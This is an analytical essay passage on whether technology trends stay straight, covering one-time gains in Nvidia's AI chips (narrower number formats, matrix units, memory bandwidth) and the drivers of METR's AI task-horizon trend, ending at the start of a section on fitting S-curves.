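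Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation for a trend chosen in advance, but a reasonable one for the straightest of several hundred. Among a thousand measures like this, we would expect about 28 to pass the looser test and one to pass the stricter test by luck alone. Even Moore's law might not pass. In Tuomi's figures, the doubling time for Intel's processors ranged from 22 to 54 months, although each figure covers less than a decade.

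The number of straight trends we should expect by chance depends on how many measures people could have plotted, which no study has determined. Sood and colleagues compared forecasts rather than counting straight trends, Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that were not improving, and AI Impacts looked for jumps. *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) discusses a study by Singh, Triulzi and Magee that uses patents to predict how fast every technology improves. This would give a much fuller list of technologies, but we can't tell from a predicted average rate whether the improvement was steady.

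A better test would choose the trends before looking at how straight they are. Researchers could, for example, take every performance figure in a set of engineering handbooks from 1980 and follow each one to the present, including those that people stopped reporting. They could then compare the growth rates from one decade to the next with those of random walks. Nobody appears to have done this, so we don't know whether straight trends are more common than selection and luck alone would produce.

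## Which gains in AI chips can be made only once?

Nvidia is the largest maker of AI chips, and the trend in their speed is called Huang's Law after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes a thousandfold gain in the speed of a single chip in ten years, or a doubling every year. Transistor counts took about twice as long to double. Much of the difference came from changes that designers can make only a few times. They can switch a chip from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, then 8-bit and 4-bit, but a number can't have less than one bit.

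AI chips spend most of their time multiplying a model's parameters by input data and adding up the results. The parameters are billions of numbers set during training. Designers can speed up the calculation by using numbers with fewer bits, circuits that do many multiplications at once, and faster memory.

### Narrower numbers

A 32-bit floating-point number has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the power of two that sets its size) and 23 for its digits. The 16-bit format BF16 keeps the 8 exponent bits but has only 7 for the digits, so it covers the same range less precisely. Common 8-bit formats have 4 or 5 exponent bits. A 4-bit number has 1 sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 digit bit, so it can take only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

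The work of multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their width, because each digit of one is multiplied by each digit of the other. Halving the width therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a Hot Chips conference talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives these estimates for an older manufacturing process.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Circuit area (square micrometres) |
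|---|---|---|
| Multiply 8-bit whole numbers | 0.2 | 282 |
| Multiply 32-bit whole numbers | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| Multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| Multiply 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory on the chip | 5 | – |
| Read 32 bits from main memory | 640 | – |

Multiplying whole numbers with a quarter as many bits takes about a sixteenth of the energy. Moving them takes a quarter of the energy, because the energy needed to move data is proportional to the number of bits. But moving data uses far more energy than multiplying does, and fetching a 32-bit number from main memory takes about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it.

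Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible. The later ones also save less, because very narrow numbers need a shared scale, which takes up space. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an 8-bit scale for each block of 16 numbers. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the scale is 0.005, so the format's largest value, 6, stands for 0.03, and 0.5 stands for 0.0025. The scale adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5. With the same scales, 2-bit numbers would take up 2.5 bits each, a saving of 44% instead of 50%.

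### How few bits can a model use?

Rounding makes a model behave as if it had fewer parameters. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at different precisions and fitted this formula:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the actual number of parameters, P is the number of bits, and γ (gamma) measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term is cubed because rounding affects three parts of the calculation. Kumar and colleagues assume that the compute a calculation needs is proportional to its number of bits, and estimate that training makes the best use of compute at 7 to 8 bits.

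The table shows what this means if γ is 3.9, in which case training takes the least compute at about 7.5 bits. It compares models of equal quality trained on the same data.

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Training cost (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.8 |

Reducing precision from 16 bits to 8 cuts the cost by over a quarter, but going from 8 to 4 loses most of that saving because the model has to be much larger. At 2 bits, the cost is higher than at 16.

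The best precision depends on how well engineers handle the rounding, though. *QuEST* (2025) introduced a training method for which 4 bits worked better than any higher precision and slightly better than 3. Better methods therefore roughly halved the best number of bits in a few months. Further reductions may be possible in theory, since *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) finds that low precision need not set a lower limit on a model's errors if the model and its training both keep growing. But *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that a model of fixed size loses more effective parameters to rounding when it trains on more data, which is a disadvantage for the largest training runs.

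Large models can now train mostly at 4 bits. In NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a model with 12 billion parameters was trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed within 1% of an 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly over 1.5% worse. The two models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 62.58% against 62.62%, but the 4-bit model was about three points behind on coding.

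NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a much larger run, which trained a model with 550 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At three points in training, the team switched a copy of the model to 16 bits and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% worse on average. This test takes much less compute than training a second model at 16 bits from the start, but it could miss any lasting damage from the earlier 4-bit training.

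Neither model was trained entirely at 4 bits. Training broke down when Nvidia's engineers converted every linear layer (the layers that do most of the multiplying), so they kept about 15% of the network at higher precision. Better rounding methods haven't removed this need. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best available techniques, but their 8-billion-parameter model still broke down after 300 billion tokens when all its layers used 4 bits. They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Kumar and colleagues had used at most 26 billion, so small experiments like theirs are weak evidence of where the limit is for large models.

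The layers left at 16 bits limit the gain in speed, just as the sequential part of a program does in Amdahl's law. Nvidia's GB200 chip multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones. If 15% of the work stays at 16 bits, the whole job runs only

1 / (0.15 + 0.85/4) = 2.8 times as fast

The later GB300 raises the 4-bit advantage from four times to six, but it raises the overall gain to only 3.4 times. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup of 1.9 times over 8-bit training for a model with 405 billion parameters.

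Companies can also train at higher precision and convert the finished model to lower precision. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of one model on 13 benchmarks. The 4-bit version was worse on seven and better on four, and scored about 0.15 percentage points lower on average. With losses this small, the halving to 4 bits is already largely available to anyone who runs a model, so it is no longer a future gain.

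### One instruction, many multiplications

A processor has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers before it can calculate anything. Dally estimates that this takes 30 picojoules, while multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes 1.5. Preparation therefore uses 95% of the energy.

Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, spread the fixed cost over many calculations. One instruction multiplies two small grids of numbers. If each grid is 4 by 4, there are 16 results and each needs four multiplications, so the instruction does 64. The energy per multiplication is

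a + F/n

where a is the energy of the arithmetic, F is the fixed cost and n is the number of multiplications per instruction.

| Instruction (16-bit numbers) | Multiplications | Energy for arithmetic | Fixed energy | Total per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Four multiplications | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9.0 |
| Two 4-by-4 grids | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 |

The energy per multiplication falls 14-fold from the first row to the last. But even if designers eliminated the fixed energy overhead, the last figure would fall only to 1.7 picojoules, a saving of 21%. For Nvidia's 8-bit version, the overhead is 16% of the total. (Dally's slide lists overheads of 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%, but the first two are relative to the arithmetic and the last two are shares of the total.) Larger grids can't save more than the remaining overhead, so this driver is close to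 its limit.

### When memory sets the speed

Fast arithmetic is useless if the numbers arrive late. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor in the same package and connects to it through a very large number of short wires. A simple rule gives the speed of a calculation:

speed = the lesser of (arithmetic rate) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

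Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can do 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 3.4 trillion bytes a second. To write one token for one user, the chip reads each of the model's parameters once and uses it for two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An 8-bit parameter is one byte, so the chip does two operations for each byte it reads. If it serves several users together, it can use each parameter for all of them before reading the next.

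| Users served together | Operations per byte | Operations per second (trillions) | Share of arithmetic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.8 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 64 | 218 | 11% |
| 128 | 256 | 870 | 44% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 2,000 | 100% |

When a chip serves one user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A model with 70 billion parameters could write at most 49 tokens a second, because the chip must read all the parameters for each token, which takes a 49th of a second. Doubling the arithmetic rate would not raise this limit, but storing the parameters in 4.5 bits each would raise it to 86. Real speeds are lower because the chip must also read each user's conversation so far. Kumar and colleagues point out that training usually has enough operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy.

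Switching from ordinary graphics memory to stacked memory was a one-time gain, but manufacturers have kept improving the stacks. In a 2023 study of 47 AI chips, Epoch AI estimated that bandwidth doubled about every four years and 32-bit arithmetic every 2.3 years. At those rates, the number of operations per byte needed to keep a chip busy doubles in a little over five years, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of more and more tasks.

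### What made up the thousandfold gain?

Dally's chart of Nvidia's chips starts with the K20X and ends with the H100. The years in the table are launch years.

| Chip | Year | Operations per second (trillions) | Multiple of previous chip | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | – | – |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | 1.7 | – |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 3.1 | 16-bit numbers |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 5.9 | Matrix units |
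| Q8000 | 2018 | 261 | 2.1 | 8-bit matrix units |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 4.8 | Skipping of zeros |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 3.2 | 8-bit floating point |

This looks a lot like the succession account. The M40 was 2.2 doublings below a line that starts in 2012 and doubles every year, but every chip from the V100 onwards is within about a third of a doubling of that line, and each of those chips added a different feature. However, the chart counts operations on 32-bit numbers for the K20X but on 8-bit numbers for the H100, so its points don't all measure the same thing.

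Dally attributes the gain to four factors:

16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000

Using fewer bits per number contributed a factor of 16, complex instructions such as those for matrix units a factor of 12.5, and better manufacturing a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of 2 comes from sparsity, which lets the chip skip two of every four parameters if they are zero. Sparsity only helps developers who prune their models to fit that pattern, and without it the H100 is rated at 2,000 trillion operations rather than 4,000.

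The factors equal 4.0, 3.6, 1.3 and 1.0 doublings. Only manufacturing could continue at much the same pace. With manufacturing alone, chips would have become 2.5 times as fast in ten years, a growth rate of 10% a year and a doubling time of 7.6 years.

That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the split is rough. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, so manufacturing provided 11 times as many transistors, not 2.5. The split also leaves out power use, which tripled from 235 to 700 watts. A better check is to compare the chips on the old measure, 32-bit operations without matrix units. The H100 does 67 trillion of these a second, 17 times as many as the K20X. That is a doubling every 2.4 years, close to Epoch AI's estimate for chips in general.

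The rest of the gain, a factor of about 60, came from narrower numbers, matrix units and sparsity. At the 32-bit pace, speed grows about 33% a year. To double their speed every year, chips need one-time gains that multiply it by another 1.5 annually. At that rate, the twofold gain from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers is used up in about 20 months.

### Are the one-time gains nearly spent?

Tim Dettmers, who developed widely used methods for running models at low precision, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that later progress came from one-off features: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, stacked memory, hardware for moving data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thinks chip makers have already adopted the best 4-bit formats, so any further change would trade memory for speed or the reverse. That leaves improvements in memory,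 packaging and the design of whole racks of chips, and he thinks the gains from racks could run out in 2026 or 2027.

The dates are slightly off, because Nvidia introduced the first three of these features in 2016 and 2017. But the list matches Dally's, and the argument about the limits of matrix units and bit widths is sound.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic rate, and running a model often uses less than 10%. Fu also expected gains from 4-bit training and noted that the models of 2025 had been trained on older chips. He and Dettmers discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed the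 overhead of moving data.

Fu is right that there is plenty of room for improvement, but this gain is also limited, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its arithmetic rate. Raising utilisation from 20% to 60% would triple the useful speed, which would make up for the missing 1.5-fold annual gain for 2.7 years. Some of the idle time comes from waiting for memory, which better software can only partly avoid. When models catch up with newer hardware, users see gains that chip designers have already made. Fu's argument is therefore more relevant to when progress slows than to whether the one-time gains run out.

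Nvidia's GB200 is evidence for Dettmers's argument. Without sparsity, it does about 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, five times the H100's 8-bit rate. Halving the width of the numbers accounts for a factor of two, and using two large dies instead of one accounts for another, which leaves only a factor of 1.25 for everything else.

The next generation is harder to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that chips will no longer improve much. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Rubin chip would be 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor at 4-bit training, with 2.8 times the memory bandwidth and 1.6 times as many transistors. Rubin still has two main dies and uses no fewer bits per number. These are Nvidia's own peak figures, though, and Dettmers's claim is about performance for a given cost, which also depends on the chips' price and power use.

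Since speed is due to rise more than twice as much as the transistor count, Nvidia has probably given more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 had already raised the 4-bit rate relative to the 16-bit rate. Nvidia can continue this shift for a while, but it is another one-time gain because a chip has limited area to reassign.

### What could come next?

Linking more chips together is the nearest option. In Nvidia's current racks, 72 chips can work almost as one. Google's Ironwood chips come in groups of at least 256 that share about 50 terabytes of memory, according to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*. If each chip holds part of a model, all the chips can read their parts at the same time, so 72 chips could in principle read the model 72 times as fast as one. But they also cost 72 times as much. Linking makes a given operation cheaper only if it keeps the chips busier, for example by letting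 each reading of the model serve more users.

The links between chips are a bottleneck. An H100 exchanges data with its neighbours at 0.9 terabytes a second, about a quarter of the speed of its own memory. Copper cables can carry signals this fast for only a metre or two, which is why many linked systems are confined to a single rack. Optical links reach much further. Nvidia says that building the optical parts into its network switches makes them 3.5 times as power-efficient, but a company can make that change only once.

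Better number formats might still help. Dally suggests storing the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. At 4 bits, the worst rounding error is 9% with a logarithmic format, 13% with floating point and 33% with whole numbers. But addition becomes harder, and Dettmers thinks gains of this kind will now be trivial.

Chips built for a single task could save more. The analyst Dylan Patel argues in *Dylan Patel: NVIDIA's New Moat* (2026) that competitors would beat Nvidia on cost and performance if Nvidia made only its main chip, and that its deal with the chip maker Groq lets it serve different parts of the market. Groq's first chip kept a model's parameters in memory on the chip. By Dally's figures, reading them from there takes about a thirteenth of the energy of reading them from main memory. But each chip held only 230 megabytes, so the 70-billion-parameter model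 in the earlier example would need more than 300 of them.

Dally also describes an experimental Nvidia chip that does 95.6 trillion operations per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100. It works on 4-bit numbers, half of which are zero in the test, and runs at a very low voltage. At its lowest voltage it runs at about a twelfth of its top speed, so a company that wanted the full energy saving would need about twelve times as much silicon to do the same work in the same time.

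## What has driven the growth of AI task horizons?

Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in the compute used to train leading AI models. Developers have also bought more chips, trained for longer, improved their algorithms and, since 2024, taught models to reason. Over the same years, the time horizons METR measures have grown from seconds to hours, though not at a constant rate.

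### Is the line straight?

METR's first paper on time horizons, from March 2025, found that they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR switched from a set of 170 tasks to one of 228, with twice as many that take people eight hours or more, and fitted the trend over three periods.

| Period | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 | 3.6× |
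| Since 2023 | 131 | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 17× |

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so this estimate does not necessarily mean that growth has slowed since January.

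The log plot has at least two fairly straight stretches, with a bend around 2024. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, doubling 6.7 times in about four years, or once every 7.3 months. It then rose to 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling another 6.5 times in 32 months, or once every 4.9 months.

The trend before 2023 is poorly tested because it depends on three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and METR has not run any of them on the new tasks. With so few data points, the pace of growth could have varied a good deal without anyone noticing.

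Forecasts based on the older trend soon looked too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, while the older trend implied slightly less than 20. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month with an estimated horizon of 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks were unreliable.

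### How much of the bend comes from the measurement?

Some of the measured growth in AI task horizons depends on which tasks METR uses. New tasks lowered its estimate for the first GPT-4 by 35% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The change in tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but it had no strict rule for choosing them, and it has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest.

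Errors in the human times matter less for the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, accounting for people who failed a task and for times based on few attempts. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The human times would then be too short by a margin that grows with task difficulty, and the true slope would be steeper.

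Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, which may also explain part of the bend. Models that improved steadily would pass through that range quickly, and the leading models passed through it between 2023 and early 2025. However, they kept up the pace afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

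A more radical objection is that the straight line comes from the formula. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a log-linear trend follows almost automatically once METR assumes a logistic curve, picks models likely to set a record and tests them on tasks that developers are trying to master. This is partly right. METR's original tasks ran from about a second to 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If 170 tasks were spread evenly over that range, a model's horizon would double for every ten extra tasks it solved. Solving ten more tasks every seven months would then look like exponential growth. But the formula doesn't determine how quickly developers get models to solve each further ten tasks, so it can't explain a steady pace or the change in pace.

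A separate test shows much less of a bend in the trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to 17 unusual machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026. On its figures, horizons doubled every 5.3 months up to June 2024 and every 4.6 months after that. However, only three models come from the earlier period, and language models guessed how long the problems would take a human. The author's own guesses for three of the problems were between a third and an eighth as long.

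### Larger and longer training runs

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Until 2024, larger pretraining runs were the most visible source of progress. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 among its parts, using the ten largest models at each date.

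| Driver | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.7× | 0.76 |
| Longer training runs | 1.5× | 0.61 |
| Faster chips | 1.4× | 0.50 |
| Sum of the three | 3.6× | 1.87 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.2× | 2.06 |

The parts don't quite add up to the total because Epoch AI doesn't have every figure for every model. Developers may also be keeping their chips busier, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but this estimate is based on only 22 models.

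Longer runs are the driver closest to a ceiling. Suppose a run has to finish by a certain date. Starting earlier gives it more time, but it then has to use older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money. Together that is about 4-fold, so g is 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Runs were on course to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The ceiling also falls when other drivers speed up. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, the best length would be less than six months.

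### Better algorithms, or a bigger budget?

An often-cited estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) attributes most of the gain it can explain to two inventions.

Researchers trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much each improvement reduced the compute needed. Most saved less than half the compute. Because the improvements overlapped, together they reduced compute 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Models of progress that simply multiply the gains from different drivers may therefore overstate the total.

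The larger of the two inventions was the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The other invention was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, of which the Transformer contributed 352-fold, the new rule 3.7-fold, and everything else about 2.6-fold. On a log scale, the two inventions make up 88% of the total.

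Because the gains from a new design depend on scale, growing compute can keep producing "algorithmic" progress long after the invention. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. If developers use 4.1 times as much compute each year, the advantage grows by about 50% a year even if nobody invents anything. Comparing each year's models with an LSTM would show steady exponential progress, while comparing them with the first Transformers would show none. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that steady growth in compute may explain most of the apparent regularity of algorithmic progress.

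Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 also remains unexplained, though they cite an argument that 22,000 is about ten times too high, which would close the gap. Their study covers only pretraining, and most of the newer drivers apply after pretraining.

### Reasoning, longer answers and tools

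In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. In this method, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for solutions that pass a check. The method works best where a computer can check the solutions, as in mathematics and programming.

On WeirdML, o1-preview's horizon was 6.2 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for the best model three months earlier. That is a rise of 1.7 doublings in a period when the trend would have produced 0.6. Over the next seven months the record rose by only 0.4 doublings, to 8.4 hours, which put it almost exactly back on the trend line. This pattern would fit a new driver that arrived abruptly and then paused. But the error bars are nearly a factor of two in each direction, so the step could also be noise.

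Larger amounts of reinforcement learning did not bring further jumps of this size in METR's data. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that more reinforcement learning might push the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours on METR's tasks at the time. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so growth was faster but still fairly smooth.

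Reinforcement learning should also level off, because its share of training compute can only rise so far. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can raise that share tenfold and still have 90% left for other training. At 50%, the share can only double, and after that compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total training compute.

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, because they write out long chains of thought. Agents, which work through a task in many steps, use more still. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. This spending makes longer horizons harder to interpret, because part of the gain may come from paying more per task. Filan (2026) raised this possibility with one of METR's researchers in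 *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of METR's trend that separates the effect of this spending from that of better training.

Agents also depend on software that lets a model run commands, read files and try again after an error. When METR replaced its own version of this software with a public one, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while those of three other models changed by less than 20%. These differences are small compared with a trend of 13 doublings. But both versions provided the basic tools, so the comparison doesn't measure how much models gained from having tools at all.

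### Did reinforcement learning bend the line?

Joel Becker, who works at METR, doubts that reinforcement learning was the main cause, although the timing fits. He offers three other explanations in *Straight lines on graphs*.

One possible explanation is that METR's tasks have become more like the tasks on which developers train their models, because both METR and developers need problems that a computer can check easily. If so, the improvement on those tasks would be real, but growth would be slower on a broader set. Becker also suggests that METR's harder tasks may favour AI. In some, for example, a model can repeatedly check its score and adjust its answer much faster than a person can.

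The third explanation is luck. METR's trend has about 20 effective data points, which is too few to tell a bend from noise with much confidence, especially when people chose the date of the bend after seeing the data. Luck has become a less likely explanation over time, because the November 2026 doubling time is still about half the original one even with many new models included. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. But most of its benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so it is weaker evidence against Becker's first explanation.

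If reinforcement learning did speed up progress, Becker would separate two kinds of growth. Pretraining improves almost every ability, perhaps with a doubling time of six months, because its data come from all kinds of sources. Later training adds growth in the fields a company chooses, such as software engineering. On this view, the trend line since 2024 combines general progress with additional progress in a few kinds of work.

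### Work that is harder to check

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results fit the idea that reinforcement learning helps less where feedback is slow or unclear.

However, AI can be worse at a kind of task and still improve at it just as quickly. Newsroom America also reports that models were "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year earlier, but METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Becker starts by assuming that AI improves at a similar rate in most fields but began further behind in some. Two verbal ratings are too little evidence to show whether this is true, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

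Work inside AI companies is another test, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents had a mixed record there. In Udinmwen's account, their success rates were 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours and 79% on checks of training runs, but only 25% on complex programming for the systems that run models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons, using an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. For 1 September 2026, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on the METR scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

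Naam lists three objections to the comparison. The first is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right measure. Naam converted scores on that index into METR horizons, so 26.7 hours is an estimate rather than a measurement. It also lies beyond the range that METR's older tasks could measure reliably.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case the best model overall is a poor guide to theirs. But the ratios are still 33 and 41 when Naam compares those companies' own models with estimates for the same models.

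The remaining objection is that some internal tasks may be impossible, which matters a great deal at an 80% success rate. If no one can do 15% of the tasks, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's logistic curve, the log-odds of 94% are twice those of 80%, so if a model's 80% horizon would otherwise be a fifth of its 50% horizon, the impossible tasks cut it to a twenty-fifth. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no task is short enough for the model to reach 80%.

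OpenAI's own figures suggest that many failures on short tasks have causes other than length. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours, at least ten times the 12-minute horizon that Naam derives at 80%, so success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Some of the short tasks may be impossible, and models may lack the background knowledge for others. METR describes its tasks as self-contained work that a new hire could do without knowing the project, and the agents it tests do worse on messier work.

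The gap in level is therefore partly due to different kinds of task and different thresholds. The slower growth inside OpenAI would be more damaging to METR's trend, since it would support Becker's view that the tests capture a shrinking share of work. So far, the data on that slower growth cover only about five months.

### One cause or a succession?

Most of these drivers use compute. Larger runs need it directly, the Transformer's advantage grew with it, and reinforcement learning and long answers are newer ways of using it. One interpretation is that horizons grew steadily because compute did, and each invention merely let developers use the next increase. The growth rates match well over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, when training compute doubled about 2.1 times a year and horizons about 1.9 times. This interpretation would also explain why different fields improve at similar rates.

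But the same reading doesn't explain the bend well. Training compute has grown at nearly the same rate since 2018 as since 2010, with no sign that its pace doubled in 2024. Horizons went from fewer than two doublings a year to more than three, so something else must explain at least one extra doubling a year. The most likely causes are reinforcement learning and longer answers, though part of the bend may come from the choice of tasks.

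In 2024, the new methods came on top of compute that was still growing, and the trend line for task horizons bent upwards. For the line to stay straight, pretraining would have had to slow by as much as the new methods added, so this was not quite input substitution. There is better evidence of succession within the separate drivers, such as gains from one network design following gains from another, than in the horizon itself.

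The next driver may be AI's own work on AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect with access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. If so, this driver differs from the others because each improvement in the models also speeds up the search for the next one. Outsiders can do little to check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

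## Can past data show when a trend will bend?

Each driver of AI task horizons should level off eventually. Several researchers have tried to estimate from METR's existing measurements when the overall trend will bend, but the measurements fit very different future trends about equally well.

### Two ceilings, nearly the same data

Early in an S-curve, the ceiling hardly affects the numbers. If an exponential with the same start and initial growth rate would have reached E, a logistic curve with ceiling K reaches

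T = E / (1 + E/K)

When E is 1% of K, the S-curve is only 1% below the exponential. Suppose a time horizon starts at one minute and initially doubles every six months. The table compares a ceiling of 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) with one of 100,000 minutes (about ten months of full-time work).

| Year | No ceiling (minutes) | Ceiling of 1,000 minutes | Ceiling of 100,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
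| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 942 | 14,078 |

The two S-curves stay within about 6% of each other for the first three years, although one ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other. They don't differ by a factor of two, which is METR's error bar for a single model, until year five. By then the lower curve has already passed its midpoint.

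Data on several models would reveal the difference somewhat sooner, but the analyst also has to estimate the initial growth rate and the midpoint from the same points. Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard* fits S-curves to smartphone ownership in the United States and to deaths from the 2003 SARS outbreak in China. Both are easier cases, because the share of people who own a phone can't exceed 100% and the outbreak was over by the time anyone fitted the curve. Nobody knows in advance whether a task horizon has a ceiling, or what it is.

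### An S-curve through fifteen models

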